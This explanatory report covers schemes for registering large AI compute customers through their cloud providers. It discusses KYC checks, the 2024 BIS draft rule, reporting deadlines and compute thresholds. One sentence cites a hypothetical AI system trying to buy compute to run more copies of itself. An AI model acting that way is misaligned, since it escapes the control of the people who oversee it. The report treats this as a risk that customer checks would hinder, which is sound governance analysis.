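# Registering large AI compute customers through their cloud providers: compulsory and voluntary schemes

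## How large-scale compute is bought and what registration would record

Registering AI compute customers means keeping an official record of who obtains enough computing power to train a large AI model. This computing power, called compute, comes from specialised chips, which many developers rent from companies known as compute providers. These providers already know whom they bill and for how much. Under registration proposals, either the provider or the developer would send a government authority a short record of a large customer or a large training run. Some proposals require the authority to receive the record before the chips are switched on.

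In July 2023, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) urged governments to make developers register their largest models. In October, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that cloud companies vet their biggest customers roughly as banks vet theirs. Microsoft had already suggested such a scheme.

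### Why training takes thousands of chips

A training run is one continuous or staged computation that produces or substantially changes an AI model. Its size is the number of arithmetic operations it performs, each called a FLOP. This total is the number of chips, multiplied by the seconds they run and the operations each chip completes per second. The last figure is the chip's speed, written FLOP/s, which is easy to confuse with FLOP, the unit for the total amount of computation.

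*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a pair of open Swiss language models, gives the larger model's training compute as 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which took about 6 million chip-hours. That works out to some 310 trillion operations per second for each chip. A single chip would have needed nearly seven hundred years to do the work, while 4,096 chips would need about two months before overheads. The report's estimate, which allows for overheads, is 90 days.

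Runs vary widely around that figure. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model that needed about a hundredth as much, 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. Its main stage ran for 23 days on at most 512 chips, and the developers put the cost of the whole job at €500,000, assuming €2 per chip-hour. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the Swiss team's speed per chip, finishing a run of that size in 90 days would take about 200,000 chips.

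A developer can use fewer chips and train for longer, but only up to a point. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a long run risks being overtaken by one that starts later with better versions of both. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense. The training time of frontier language models (the most capable of their day) has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, it would reach nine months around 2027, after which developers would have to scale up training mostly by using more chips.

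The run that produces a named model also uses only a small part of a developer's compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. The estimates have wide error bars, and because experiments use chips less efficiently, their share of spending is larger than their share of FLOP. Even so, a company can be a very large customer for months without starting anything it would call a final training run.

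### Owning, renting and going through a reseller

A developer can own its chips, rent them from a cloud provider, or rent them through a reseller, a company that buys compute from a provider and sells it on.

Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. Others find it hard to own compute because of the upfront cost of chips, buildings, power and cooling, which very large firms can bear more easily. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason developers so often rent.

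Some of the best-known AI developers rent their compute, while others mostly use chips that they or their parent companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates compute use in units of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. Its median estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI and 1.19 million for Anthropic, which both rent nearly all of their compute. Google DeepMind (1.58 million) and Meta's AI lab (about 1 million) belong to parent companies that own huge numbers of chips. xAI, now part of SpaceX, used 615,000 and was the only independent developer that owned most of its chips. The ranges around these medians are broad, but OpenAI and Anthropic together account for a little under half of the five labs' total, so roughly half of the compute used by the top developers is supplied under contract by an unrelated provider.

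Companies can also fall into more than one category. Meta has signed deals to rent from Google and from CoreWeave, the largest of the newer cloud companies that specialise in AI. SpaceX rents out capacity to Anthropic and Google. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft, one of the world's biggest providers, also rents some compute from these specialist clouds and resells it to its own customers. The company that owns the chips then records Microsoft as its customer, and only Microsoft knows who the end customer is.

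Customers usually rent large-scale compute as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider supplies computing, storage or networking and customers run software of their own choice. A rule that the US government proposed in 2024 identifies IaaS by whether the customer can run software "that is not predefined", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. The category therefore includes customers who rent a thousand bare chips for a month, whatever they use the chips for, but not those who pay to use a finished chatbot.

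### What the provider learns at intake

Provider intake is the stage at which a provider opens an account, signs a contract or approves a large increase in capacity. To place a large order, the customer has to specify the type and number of chips, how the provider should network them and, often, how long they are needed. The provider can estimate FLOP from chip-hours without looking at the customer's code or data. This is only an estimate because chips in training run well below their rated speed. Denain and Wu assumed that the chips in their study ran at 15% to 35% of the rated maximum during the main stage of training.

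Intake does not automatically establish who stands behind an account. A know-your-customer (KYC) check is a procedure for finding out who a customer is, who controls it and what it wants the service for. The procedure comes from banking. The United States passed its Bank Secrecy Act, the root of its money-laundering rules, in 1970, and the Group of Seven countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to spread common standards abroad. Section 326 of the later USA PATRIOT Act required banks to run a written customer identification programme, which, according to the FDIC's *Bank Secrecy Act Examination Procedures for Customer Identification Programs* (2004), had to cover every account opened from 1 October 2003. American banks must now also identify a corporate customer's beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), examine risky customers more closely and report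 suspicious activity. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting rules until 1985 and that few banks complied before then. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

Registration begins when customer records routinely go to an authority. A KYC check alone is not registration, because a bank or cloud company can identify every customer and keep the records to itself. Heim and colleagues therefore separate record keeping from reporting. They think that in many cases providers should hold the information and release it only when an existing legal power, such as a warrant, requires it.

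### What a government would want the record for

The most basic use of registration is to show who can train a frontier model. Hadfield and colleagues complained in 2023 that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to disclose. A list of well-known laboratories would be incomplete, because most AI compute probably goes to other users, according to Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, and some of them may have enough to attempt a large training run.

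Officials could also compare a provider's record with developers' own reports. Heim and colleagues warn that self-reporting may become less reliable as companies gain reasons to obscure their results. Published documentation is also thin. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 openly released models or groups of models against a fixed list of disclosure criteria, and only two met the criterion for compute used in final training. The standard was strict, and some that failed did report chip-hours or a budget. Disclosure is not steadily improving, however. When the study compared successive releases in the same family, it found ten losses and six gains on the compute criteria. OLMo 3, from one of the more open families, lost the credit its predecessor had earned for disclosing its final training compute and naming its compute provider.

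Export controls are a third reason, and the one that has interested the US government most directly. Egan and Heim pointed out in 2023 that US rules barred the shipping of certain chips to China but let Chinese companies use the same chips remotely in someone else's data centre. They did not want to ban this access, reasoning that an exported chip cannot be recalled, whereas a provider can cut off access to a rented one at any moment if it knows who the customer is.

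Registration records would also let investigators trace an account number to a person or company if a model causes harm or a customer turns out to be a front. Egan and Heim add a stranger case, in which an AI system tries to buy compute to run more copies of itself. Checking that the customer is a legitimate legal entity would at least hinder this.

### Customers, runs, models and licences

These purposes call for different records. A register of customers, which lists organisations, suits export enforcement and incident response. It also covers the experiments and unreleased models that make up most of a developer's research spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that AI law in general should apply to large developers rather than particular models, and a customer register fits that approach. However, a customer's size is a poor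 guide to how it uses its compute. OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and serving its users, while another company might rent just as many chips only to run a finished model.

A register of training runs lists events, each with the customer, the number of chips and the start date. This is closer to what worries governments, but somebody has to decide what counts as one run and recognise it in time. The 2024 US proposal covered both kinds of information about foreign customers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), another law firm, providers would have to identify those customers to the Commerce Department and report dealings that "could result in the training of a large AI model".

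A register of finished models would collect information later than a register of compute customers. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national database to which developers would report qualifying models before releasing them to the public. An entry can describe what the model can do, which nobody can state with confidence when the chips are first rented. The database would miss models that developers trained and kept for internal use.

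None of these is a licence, which would let an official refuse to permit a project. A company that registers has done its duty once it files a complete and truthful entry, and the official who receives the entry can't reject the project as a bad idea. Hadfield and colleagues illustrate the difference with corporations and securities dealers, which register, and lawyers and hospitals, which need a licence. Their own scheme is close to licensing, though, because it would make it unlawful to use an unregistered model and would punish deceptive filings with removal from the register. A developer removed in this way would in effect lose a permit.

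### Four arrangements for filing

There are four possible arrangements for who files the register's entries, and they differ most in what happens when nobody files one.

| Arrangement | Who files | Who checks | If nobody files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-registration | The developer, by choice | Nobody has to | Nothing |
| Compulsory self-registration | The developer, by law | The authority, mostly from the developer's own account | The developer breaks the law, but the run can go ahead |
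| Compulsory filing by the provider | The provider, by law | The provider checks the customer; the authority checks the provider | The provider breaks the law, but the run can go ahead |
| Filing as a condition of service | The provider, before it supplies the compute | The provider checks the customer; the authority checks the provider | The provider may not supply the compute |

Voluntary self-registration would be no more legally binding than the safety promises that seven leading US companies made in 2023, which Egan and Heim describe as unenforceable and unlikely to affect the rest of the industry. Hadfield and colleagues propose compulsory self-registration. Developers would confidentially disclose a model's size, training methods, data and known capabilities, and customers could ask for proof of registration before using the model. Customers would thus provide an outside check, but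 only once the model exists. Before then, if a developer reports nothing, the authority cannot easily tell whether the developer had anything to report.

Requiring the provider to file removes that ambiguity for rented compute, because the provider keeps separate records and has little reason to hide its customer's plans. The 2024 US proposal took this form, but only for foreign customers. The provider does have an interest in keeping the customer, however, and if the law lets it file after service has begun, a late or missing entry may not be discovered until the training is over.

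Under registration at intake, the provider must file a record of the large customer or training run before it supplies the compute. Heim and colleagues cite airlines as a precedent for this kind of duty, since an airline must verify who its passengers are and refuse boarding in specified cases. The service can start once the provider has filed a complete record, without the approval from the authority that licensing would require.

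## How a provider's customer check could become a registration step

Suppose a company in Portugal asks an American cloud provider for 4,096 AI chips for three months, roughly what it took to train the larger Apertus model. That is nearly 9 million chip-hours, which would cost about €18 million at the €2 per chip-hour that the EngGPT2 developers assumed. Egan and Heim note that purchases in the tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, and that AI chips are so scarce that customers who want thousands of them have to request them in advance. The provider may already be vetting the customer, at least to make sure it will be paid.

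To turn that sales process into registration, the provider would collect and verify the customer's identity data, find out who owns the company and what it wants the chips for, and check the names against restricted lists. It would then compare the order with a threshold, file a record, switch on the service, and amend the record if the customer's use changed. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, drafted detailed legal text for most of these steps in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). This proposed rule would have added sections 7.300 to 7.310 to title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It applies the steps only to foreign customers and allows the provider to file after service has begun.

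### Two executive orders behind one draft

On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to make American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Hackers linked to Russia had broken into US government networks, partly by hijacking Microsoft's cloud services, and officials struggled to trace attackers who rented American servers only briefly. According to Allison and Triolo's *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (2024), the effort to require these checks stalled early in the Biden administration after companies objected.

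Joe Biden revived the plan for identity checks in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110 on AI. He extended the checks to the customers of foreign resellers and told the Commerce Department to require a report whenever a foreign customer used an American provider to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combined Biden's instructions with Donald Trump's earlier ones in one draft rule.

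The draft had not become a final rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the presidential instruction behind the training-run report. His own 2021 order remained in force. The draft cites that order as legal authority, along with emergency-powers statutes and a 2019 order on technology supply chains, but does not cite Executive Order 14110, so the department could still have finished the part on identification. Allison and Triolo had expected a final rule by the end of 2024. It is less clear what the department has done with the proposal since the revocation, and the text is safest read as a non-binding draft.

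### Collecting and verifying identity

Under the draft, each provider would write and follow a customer identification programme. Before opening an account for the Portuguese company, the provider would have to obtain the company's trading names, its principal place of business, the country under whose law it was formed and the names of its beneficial owners. It would also need an email address, a telephone number, where the company would use the service, and the means and source of payment, including a card number or cryptocurrency wallet address. Once the account was open, the provider would log the internet addresses the company used to manage it.

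The provider would first use this information to establish whether the company or any of its beneficial owners was foreign. If they were all US persons, a category that includes anybody located in the United States, the draft would impose no further duties for that account. The provider would have to exercise reasonable diligence in checking a customer's claim to be a US person.

Egan and Heim ask for more information from far fewer customers. They ask companies for details including proof of incorporation, articles of association, a tax number and the names of directors, senior managers and board members. For key personnel and beneficial owners, they also ask for aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government identity document number. BIS decided against asking for national identification numbers because public comments had persuaded it that verifying them would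 be unduly burdensome and unnecessary.

The two lists suit different groups of customers. Egan and Heim would apply theirs only to companies training models about as large as the leading ones, which will have given similar documents to their banks. The BIS definition of IaaS covers anyone who rents a small virtual server or signs up for a free trial. Egan and Heim suggested combining the approaches, with light checks for every account under the 2021 order and full due diligence above the threshold.

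Providers today vary in what customer information they collect. Companies told the Commerce Department in 2021 that providers gathered no uniform set of data before opening an account, although most required an email address and a payment method. Heim and colleagues are more optimistic, noting that providers often hold many kinds of customer records for billing, marketing and legal purposes. Both accounts may well be right, because a new customer can open a small account with little more than a payment card, but negotiating an €18 million contract produces far more records.

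The provider then has to check what the customer has told it. Under the draft, it must form a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity, using documents, other methods or both. Egan and Heim propose that it consult government registries at home and abroad. These checks can still fail if the company is properly registered but is a front for someone else.

The draft calls for providers to verify customers before opening accounts, but it also lets providers set terms for using an account while verification continues, perhaps with restricted permissions or closer monitoring. BIS asked for comments on whether to allow this. Provisional access does little harm when someone is renting a single server, but a few weeks of access to 4,096 chips could cover a large part of the training run, so a registration rule would have to forbid provisional access for large orders.

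### Checking what the compute is for

The provider must next identify the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it, and ask what the company wants the compute for. Egan and Heim propose that customers describe their purpose in general terms and, where relevant, give details of anyone to whom they will sublet the chips. The provider can't easily check that description, because cloud companies generally promise not to look at their customers' code and data. Some sell "confidential computing" services that make it technically impossible for them to look.

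Heim and colleagues examined how much a provider could do without looking at its customers' code or data. They divided the provider's possible role in AI regulation into four functions: security, record keeping, verification and enforcement. The table gives their 2024 judgement of what was feasible with the data and controls providers had.

| Function | What the provider would do | Feasibility in 2024 |
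|---|---|---|
| Security | Protect the buildings, hardware and networks that hold customers' models | Probably good enough against opportunistic attackers if customers do their part, but not against well-resourced experts |
| Record keeping | Keep data on customers and their usage | Highly feasible, and already common |
| Verification of identity | Confirm who a large customer is | Likely feasible |
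| Verification of the type of work | Distinguish large-scale training from running a finished model | Likely feasible |
| Verification of the amount of compute | Estimate how many operations the work used | Feasible |
| Verification of code and data | Check, for example, what data the customer trains on | Impossible without seeing the code or data |
| Enforcement against an account | Cut off a customer | Highly feasible |
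| Enforcement against a model | Cut off one particular model | Impossible without seeing the code or data |

A provider could therefore check a stated purpose only roughly. The details of the order offer some evidence, since Egan and Heim say that training a model and serving users tend to differ in chip-hours and networking. If the Portuguese company said it would run a chatbot and then trained a new model, the provider would have a good chance of noticing, but it could not tell whether the model was for translating contracts or writing malware. An authority should treat the purpose in a register as the customer's own claim, even when the provider has checked everything it can.

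### Screening and warning signs

The provider would also check the names of the company, its owners and its directors against government lists. Egan and Heim mention the Treasury's list of sanctioned people and organisations and the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the foreign organisations it names. A match would give the provider reason to stop the order or alert officials. If there is no match, the provider learns only that the names are not listed, which is little reassurance about a recently formed company.

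For this reason, Egan and Heim add warning signs. These include directors affiliated with research institutions in a country of concern, board members with significant ties there, and large flows of data to or from that country. Other signs are that the provider can't tell where the customer's money comes from, that the customer comes from a place on the Financial Action Task Force's high-risk list (North Korea, Iran and Myanmar in August 2023), and that it requests much more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced models.

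Most of these signs require judgement. A company whose board member has "significant ties" to a country of concern could be a military front or an ordinary start-up that has recruited a well-connected professor. The provider's compliance staff would have to decide which, with a large contract at stake. The size of the request is a much easier sign to apply, because staff don't have to judge the customer's loyalties.

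Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a high-risk profile. It would keep its files on other large customers in case investigators needed them. Registration would instead give the authority a record of every customer or run above the threshold, regardless of risk. Heim and colleagues are generally cautious about routine reporting, but they accept that regulators may want to require it for large training runs.

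The BIS draft would also have let the Commerce Secretary prohibit or restrict the accounts of a foreign person who used American cloud services for cyberattacks, or of customers in a whole jurisdiction where many such people operated. This would have been a slow way to stop a training run. The preamble to the draft says that a decision would take effect 30 days after publication, but section 7.307 would excuse providers from acting on it for 180 days, twice as long as the Portuguese company would have needed its chips.

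### Filing the record

After screening, the provider would estimate the size of the run from the chip-hours ordered and compare it with the threshold, which BIS had not yet set. The draft defines the models of concern by technical conditions that the agency would publish later, and without them a provider could not have known which orders to report. In their comment on the proposal, Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), urged BIS to set a compute threshold and adjust it over time.

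Some customers add capacity gradually and cross the threshold only after months of service. Egan and Heim propose that providers set alerts at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off any customer who reaches it without completing the checks. They expect few customers to cross gradually, because most either stay far below the level of a frontier model or intend to exceed it from the start.

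Under section 7.308 of the draft, a provider would have to report to the government once it had "knowledge" of a transaction that could result in a foreign person training one of the specified models. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, so a provider could not escape the duty by deliberately not asking. In one of the draft's examples, an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in credits for its own cloud service. If the investor has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train a model above the threshold, it must report the transaction. Allison and Triolo say that cloud credits subsidise many AI developers' research, so this example would have applied to a common kind of deal.

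The report would repeat the identity, ownership and payment details, and add facts about the training run. The provider would give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and completion dates, and information on training practices, including the model of chip used. It would also have to describe how the customer protected its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and list any incidents in the previous four years in which someone gained unauthorised access to the customer's weights or source code.

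The provider would have to certify all this as "true, correct, and complete", although it can observe only part of the information. Allison and Triolo expected cloud companies to rely on their customers for the more sensitive answers, such as the history of breaches. A provider could then certify a false report in good faith. An authority would need to know which answers came from the provider's own systems and which came from the customer, but the draft did not ask providers to identify the source of each answer.

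The draft set these deadlines, all in calendar days:

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A new provider certifies its identification programme | Before it gives any foreign customer an account |
| A provider renews its certification | Every year |
| A provider reports a training run | 15 days after the transaction, or after learning of it |
| A foreign reseller reports a training run to its American provider | 15 days after the transaction, or after learning of it |
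| The American provider passes on the reseller's report | 30 days after the transaction |
| A provider answers questions about a report or corrects an error | 15 days after the request, or after learning of the error |
| A provider hands over a copy of its own or a reseller's identification programme | 10 days after a request |

Only the first of these duties applies before service begins. BIS would have known about a new cloud company before the company took on any foreign customers, but it might not have learned about a large training run until the run had started. A signed agreement counts as a transaction, so a provider could report the run before it began. But if the provider waited until the 15-day deadline, a 90-day run that started right after signing could already be a sixth complete. If the customer had gone through a foreign reseller, a third of the run could be over before the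 report reached BIS.

Turning the report into registration at intake would take one extra sentence, forbidding the provider to supply the chips until it had filed the report. This need not delay customers much, because nearly everything on the form concerns the customer or the plans for the run, which both sides should know when they sign the contract.

Feldgoise and Dohmen advised BIS to proceed with customer identification but delay the reporting of AI training until allied governments had agreed to complementary rules. They argued that BIS has no jurisdiction over foreign cloud companies, so requiring only American providers to report training runs would give developers with good and bad intentions alike a reason to switch to foreign ones. They also thought BIS had not explained clearly enough what risk the reports were meant to address.

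Feldgoise and Dohmen acknowledge that customer identification has the same weakness, since an attacker can also rent servers from a foreign company. Their advice carries more weight for training runs, because the government would have so few to observe that losing even a handful of developers would leave a large gap in the record. Leaving was not easy in 2024, however, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the world market for cloud infrastructure, by Allison and Triolo's estimate. Egan and Heim thought that an American scheme could work alone at first but would need international support in the longer term to keep customers who valued privacy from drifting to countries with looser rules.

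Some allies were already uneasy about the American plans. Allison and Triolo describe a report in which French AI experts warned President Macron that the plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance".

Because section 7.308 covered only foreign customers, it required no report when an American company rented chips from an American provider, whatever the size of the run. OpenAI and Anthropic would not have appeared in these reports for training their own models. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the record keeping and checks to domestic customers at frontier scale. A national register would need this change anyway. The change would also remove one of the allies' grievances, that the United States was asking foreign developers for information that providers did not have to report about American ones.

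### Resellers and changes after service begins

If the Portuguese company bought its compute from a reseller in Spain, the American provider would not deal with the customer directly. The draft would have made the provider responsible for the reseller's conduct. The provider could work only with foreign resellers that ran their own identification programmes, and it would have to certify those programmes to the Commerce Department every year. If a reseller failed to fix problems, the provider would have 30 days to end the relationship. American resellers would count as providers themselves, although they could adopt their supplier's programme.

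This would give the provider a strong incentive to choose its resellers carefully, but the provider would still rely on them to identify their customers. BIS could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were, because providers treat that information as a trade secret. The annual certifications would have included a list of these resellers.

The provider can begin service once it has filed a complete record. Heim and colleagues suggest that, before granting access to the chips, the provider could also require the developer to prove that it has notified the government. This is the easiest part of the procedure to enforce, because providers routinely grant and withdraw access to accounts.

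The record may become inaccurate later. Egan and Heim would have providers watch for increases in compute that don't fit the stated project, and for patterns of use that suggest training when the customer had said it would only run a finished model. In one of the draft's examples, an American company is training a model for a foreign customer, and the transaction becomes reportable when adjustments during the work give the company reason to believe that the model will meet the technical conditions. That company can see what has changed because it is carrying out the training. A provider that only rents out the chips would have to infer the change from chip-hours and network traffic, or hear about it from the customer.

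A customer could also avoid the threshold by splitting a project among several providers, as people have split bank deposits to stay under reporting limits. Egan and Heim expect each provider to detect a single customer posing as several. They propose that providers share information to catch orders spread across companies, but warn that American antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors. They ask the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance, noting that both have said properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Providers could also use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the others.

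A register makes split orders easier to find, because the authority can add up records from different providers without competitors having to share them with each other. This works only if providers file records for orders well below the size that concerns the authority. If the filing threshold were set at that size, a customer could keep every order just below it, and the authority would receive no records of them.

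### Certification, costs and the government's work

Besides reporting individual training runs, providers would have had to certify their identification programmes every year. Each provider would explain how it verified customers and detected large training runs. It would also state how many foreign customers it had failed to verify and give the account's opening date and planned closing date for each of them. A provider could apply for an exemption from the identification duties by setting up an approved programme to deter abuse of its services, but it would still have to report training runs.

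Before BIS wrote the draft, most companies that commented on the department's 2021 consultation said they expected compliance to be a burden. Some warned that foreign customers would move to foreign providers, and others doubted that identity checks would stop skilled attackers. BIS estimated that its proposal would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, with one-off costs spread over ten years.

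The range is so wide mainly because BIS did not know how many companies the rule would affect. It assumed 25 providers for the lower figure and 1,837 for the upper one, which adds every telecommunications reseller in the United States, although BIS thought most of them did not sell cloud infrastructure. That works out to about $11,000 per company at the low end and $93,000 at the high end. These are small sums for Amazon or Microsoft, but they could matter to a small reseller.

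In its estimate, BIS also allowed an average of only 20 minutes to identify and verify a customer and keep the record, and another 20 minutes to report a training run. That seems too little time to find out how a foreign company protects its model weights and whether anyone has stolen them in the past four years, though it may be enough to fill in the form.

Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be a poor guide to the cost of registering only large AI customers, because the draft covered foreign users of every kind of cloud infrastructure. Egan and Heim proposed starting at about the amount of compute used for GPT-4, which they reported had cost an estimated $50 million to train. Few companies would spend that much, and those that did could afford a thorough check. Banks, by comparison, have to screen huge numbers of customers. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American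 financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022.

BIS could not quantify the benefits, and its estimate of the government's own costs appears to contain a mistake. It gives $409,200 for reviewing 500 notifications, with two officials spending ten hours on each at $102.30 an hour, but those numbers multiply to $1,023,000. Neither amount is large, and both cover only reading the paperwork.

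Egan and Heim proposed a more active authority, a new unit in the Commerce Department that would design the scheme with industry, enforce it and keep the threshold up to date. It would draw on the government's technical standards institute, the Treasury office that polices money laundering, and BIS. Egan and Heim also wanted it to bring in outside experts, because cloud companies would know far more than the officials supervising them and the unit might otherwise depend on the industry's view. The unit could carry out spot checks, reward employees who reported violations and order a provider to suspend service to a customer.

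The draft rule set the maximum civil fine at $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For the Portuguese order, that would be about €36 million. A person who broke the rule wilfully could go to prison for up to 20 years. Because the maximum fine grows with the contract, even a very large provider has a reason to turn down a lucrative but doubtful customer.

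### When the provider is also a competitor

Some compute providers, such as Google and SpaceX, rent capacity to companies whose AI models compete with their own. A registration rule would require these providers to ask their competitors about future training runs and pass the answers to the government. Customers might reasonably worry about who else inside the provider would see their answers.

Heim and colleagues acknowledge that competition authorities in the United States and Britain have taken an interest in the close ties between cloud companies and AI developers. They expect oversight through providers to have only a limited effect on competition, because it would apply to a few very large providers and customers. This is only partly reassuring, since these companies are the most likely to be competing with one another.

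The provider needs some of the information to fulfil the order. The draft went further and asked about training practices, the protection of model weights and past security breaches, which a developer would have good reason to keep from a competitor. Providers would have had to limit access to employees who needed the records for their work, which should exclude the staff who build the provider's own models. But outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a provider was complying.

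Keeping the sensitive answers away from the provider would be safer. Allison and Triolo suggest an international arrangement in which developers report to their own governments and cloud companies only confirm that they have. The same division could work within one country. The provider would file what it already knows, such as the customer's identity, the number of chips and the dates. The customer would send the rest directly to the authority and receive a receipt. The provider would switch on the chips once it had seen the receipt.

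The authority could then compare the provider's report with the customer's. It would have to issue the receipts automatically, or within a day or so, because making customers wait weeks for them would in practice turn registration into licensing.

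## Setting the threshold that triggers registration

The Portuguese company's order of 4,096 chips would exceed some thresholds but not others. If the chips are Nvidia H100s and run for 90 days, they could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the 10²⁵ threshold in the European Union's AI Act, but about an eighth of the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The chips' computing capacity is also five times the level at which a US export rule of November 2026 begins to apply. The three rules give different results partly because they measure different quantities. A provider can know some of these quantities before it switches on the chips, and others only later.

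### From chips to FLOP

The size of a training run follows from four numbers:

training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

The H100's peak speed is about 989 trillion operations per second for the 16-bit numbers common in training. If we assume 40% utilisation, meaning the chips reach 40% of that speed, one H100 performs about 396 trillion operations per second, or 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days therefore needs about 32,500 chips, or 70 million chip-hours.

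Two of the four numbers, the number of chips and the time, are in the contract, and the type of chip determines the third, peak speed. Nobody knows the fourth, utilisation, until the run is under way. At 15%, the bottom of the range that Denain and Wu assumed, the same run would need about 87,000 chips. The Swiss team that trained Apertus got the equivalent of 31% of an H100's peak.

Even specialists' estimates can be hard to reconcile. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10²⁶ FLOP would require around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but the formula gives about 38,000 with those inputs. They may have assumed a slower chip. If the law let providers make their own assumptions, they could reach different estimates for identical orders, so the law should fix the utilisation figure. Setting it at 100% would give the maximum compute an order could deliver, but any customer with 13,000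 H100s for 90 days would then have to register, even though it probably couldn't complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

The law would also have to say what kind of operation it counts, because a developer that trains with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones can perform about twice as many operations on the same hardware in the same time.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

Total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export controls, multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. This adjusts for the higher speeds chips reach on shorter numbers. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of a group of chips.

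The November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that give companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750 and credits the calculation to TechCrunch. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s deliver about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, a little over a third of what the larger Apertus model needed.

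Newer chips reach the same threshold in smaller numbers. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, has a TPP of 36,000, assuming a peak speed of 2,250 trillion operations per second at 16 bits.

| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at 16 bits, in trillion FLOP per second | 989 | 2,250 |
| TPP per chip | 15,824 | 36,000 |
| Chips for 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation | about 32,500 | about 14,300 |
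| Chip-hours for that run | 70 million | 31 million |
| Chips that make up 12 million TPP | about 758 | about 333 |
| What those chips deliver in 90 days at 40% utilisation | 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The last row is the same for both chips because TPP rises in proportion to speed. A law written in TPP would therefore keep roughly the same meaning as hardware improves, unlike one written in numbers of chips.

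### Four things a rule could count

A registration rule could use total training FLOP, the chip capacity a customer rents, the money it spends or the purpose it states.

| Trigger | At intake | During the run | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training FLOP | A ceiling, if the length of the rental is fixed | A running estimate | A better estimate, though only the customer has the exact figure |
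| Chip capacity | Known from the order | Known, including any additions | Known from billing records |
| Money spent | Known for a fixed contract, unknown for pay-as-you-go service | The bill so far | The final bill |
| Stated purpose | The customer's claim | A rough check against usage | The same rough check, on stored data |

Total FLOP comes closest to what most laws are meant to measure, but the provider learns it too late to use at intake. Heim and colleagues distinguish a theoretical compute budget, which the provider calculates from the hardware assigned to the customer, from an empirical one, which it measures while the chips are running. Only the theoretical budget is available at intake. It is an upper limit on any single run, because the customer may split the compute among several smaller models or leave some of it idle.

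Capacity is the only one of the four measures whose exact value the provider knows when it accepts the order. It is also very hard for customers to falsify, because the provider assigns the chips. But capacity ignores how long the customer uses them. A customer that rents 32,500 H100s for a single day has enough capacity for a 10²⁶ run but will perform only about a hundredth of one.

A capacity rule also has to define which chips are counted together. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS adds up the access that the companies concerned receive at one data centre, or across several that share work "as a unified whole". This suits an export control aimed at particular countries, but a customer register would have to add up each customer's chips across all of a provider's sites. Otherwise a company could avoid registration by renting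 chips in several cities.

The export rule also covers capacity that a data centre "will provide", as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out, and it can apply later if the use of chips already installed changes. Registration would need both features, the first so that the entry is filed before service begins and the second to catch customers whose use grows.

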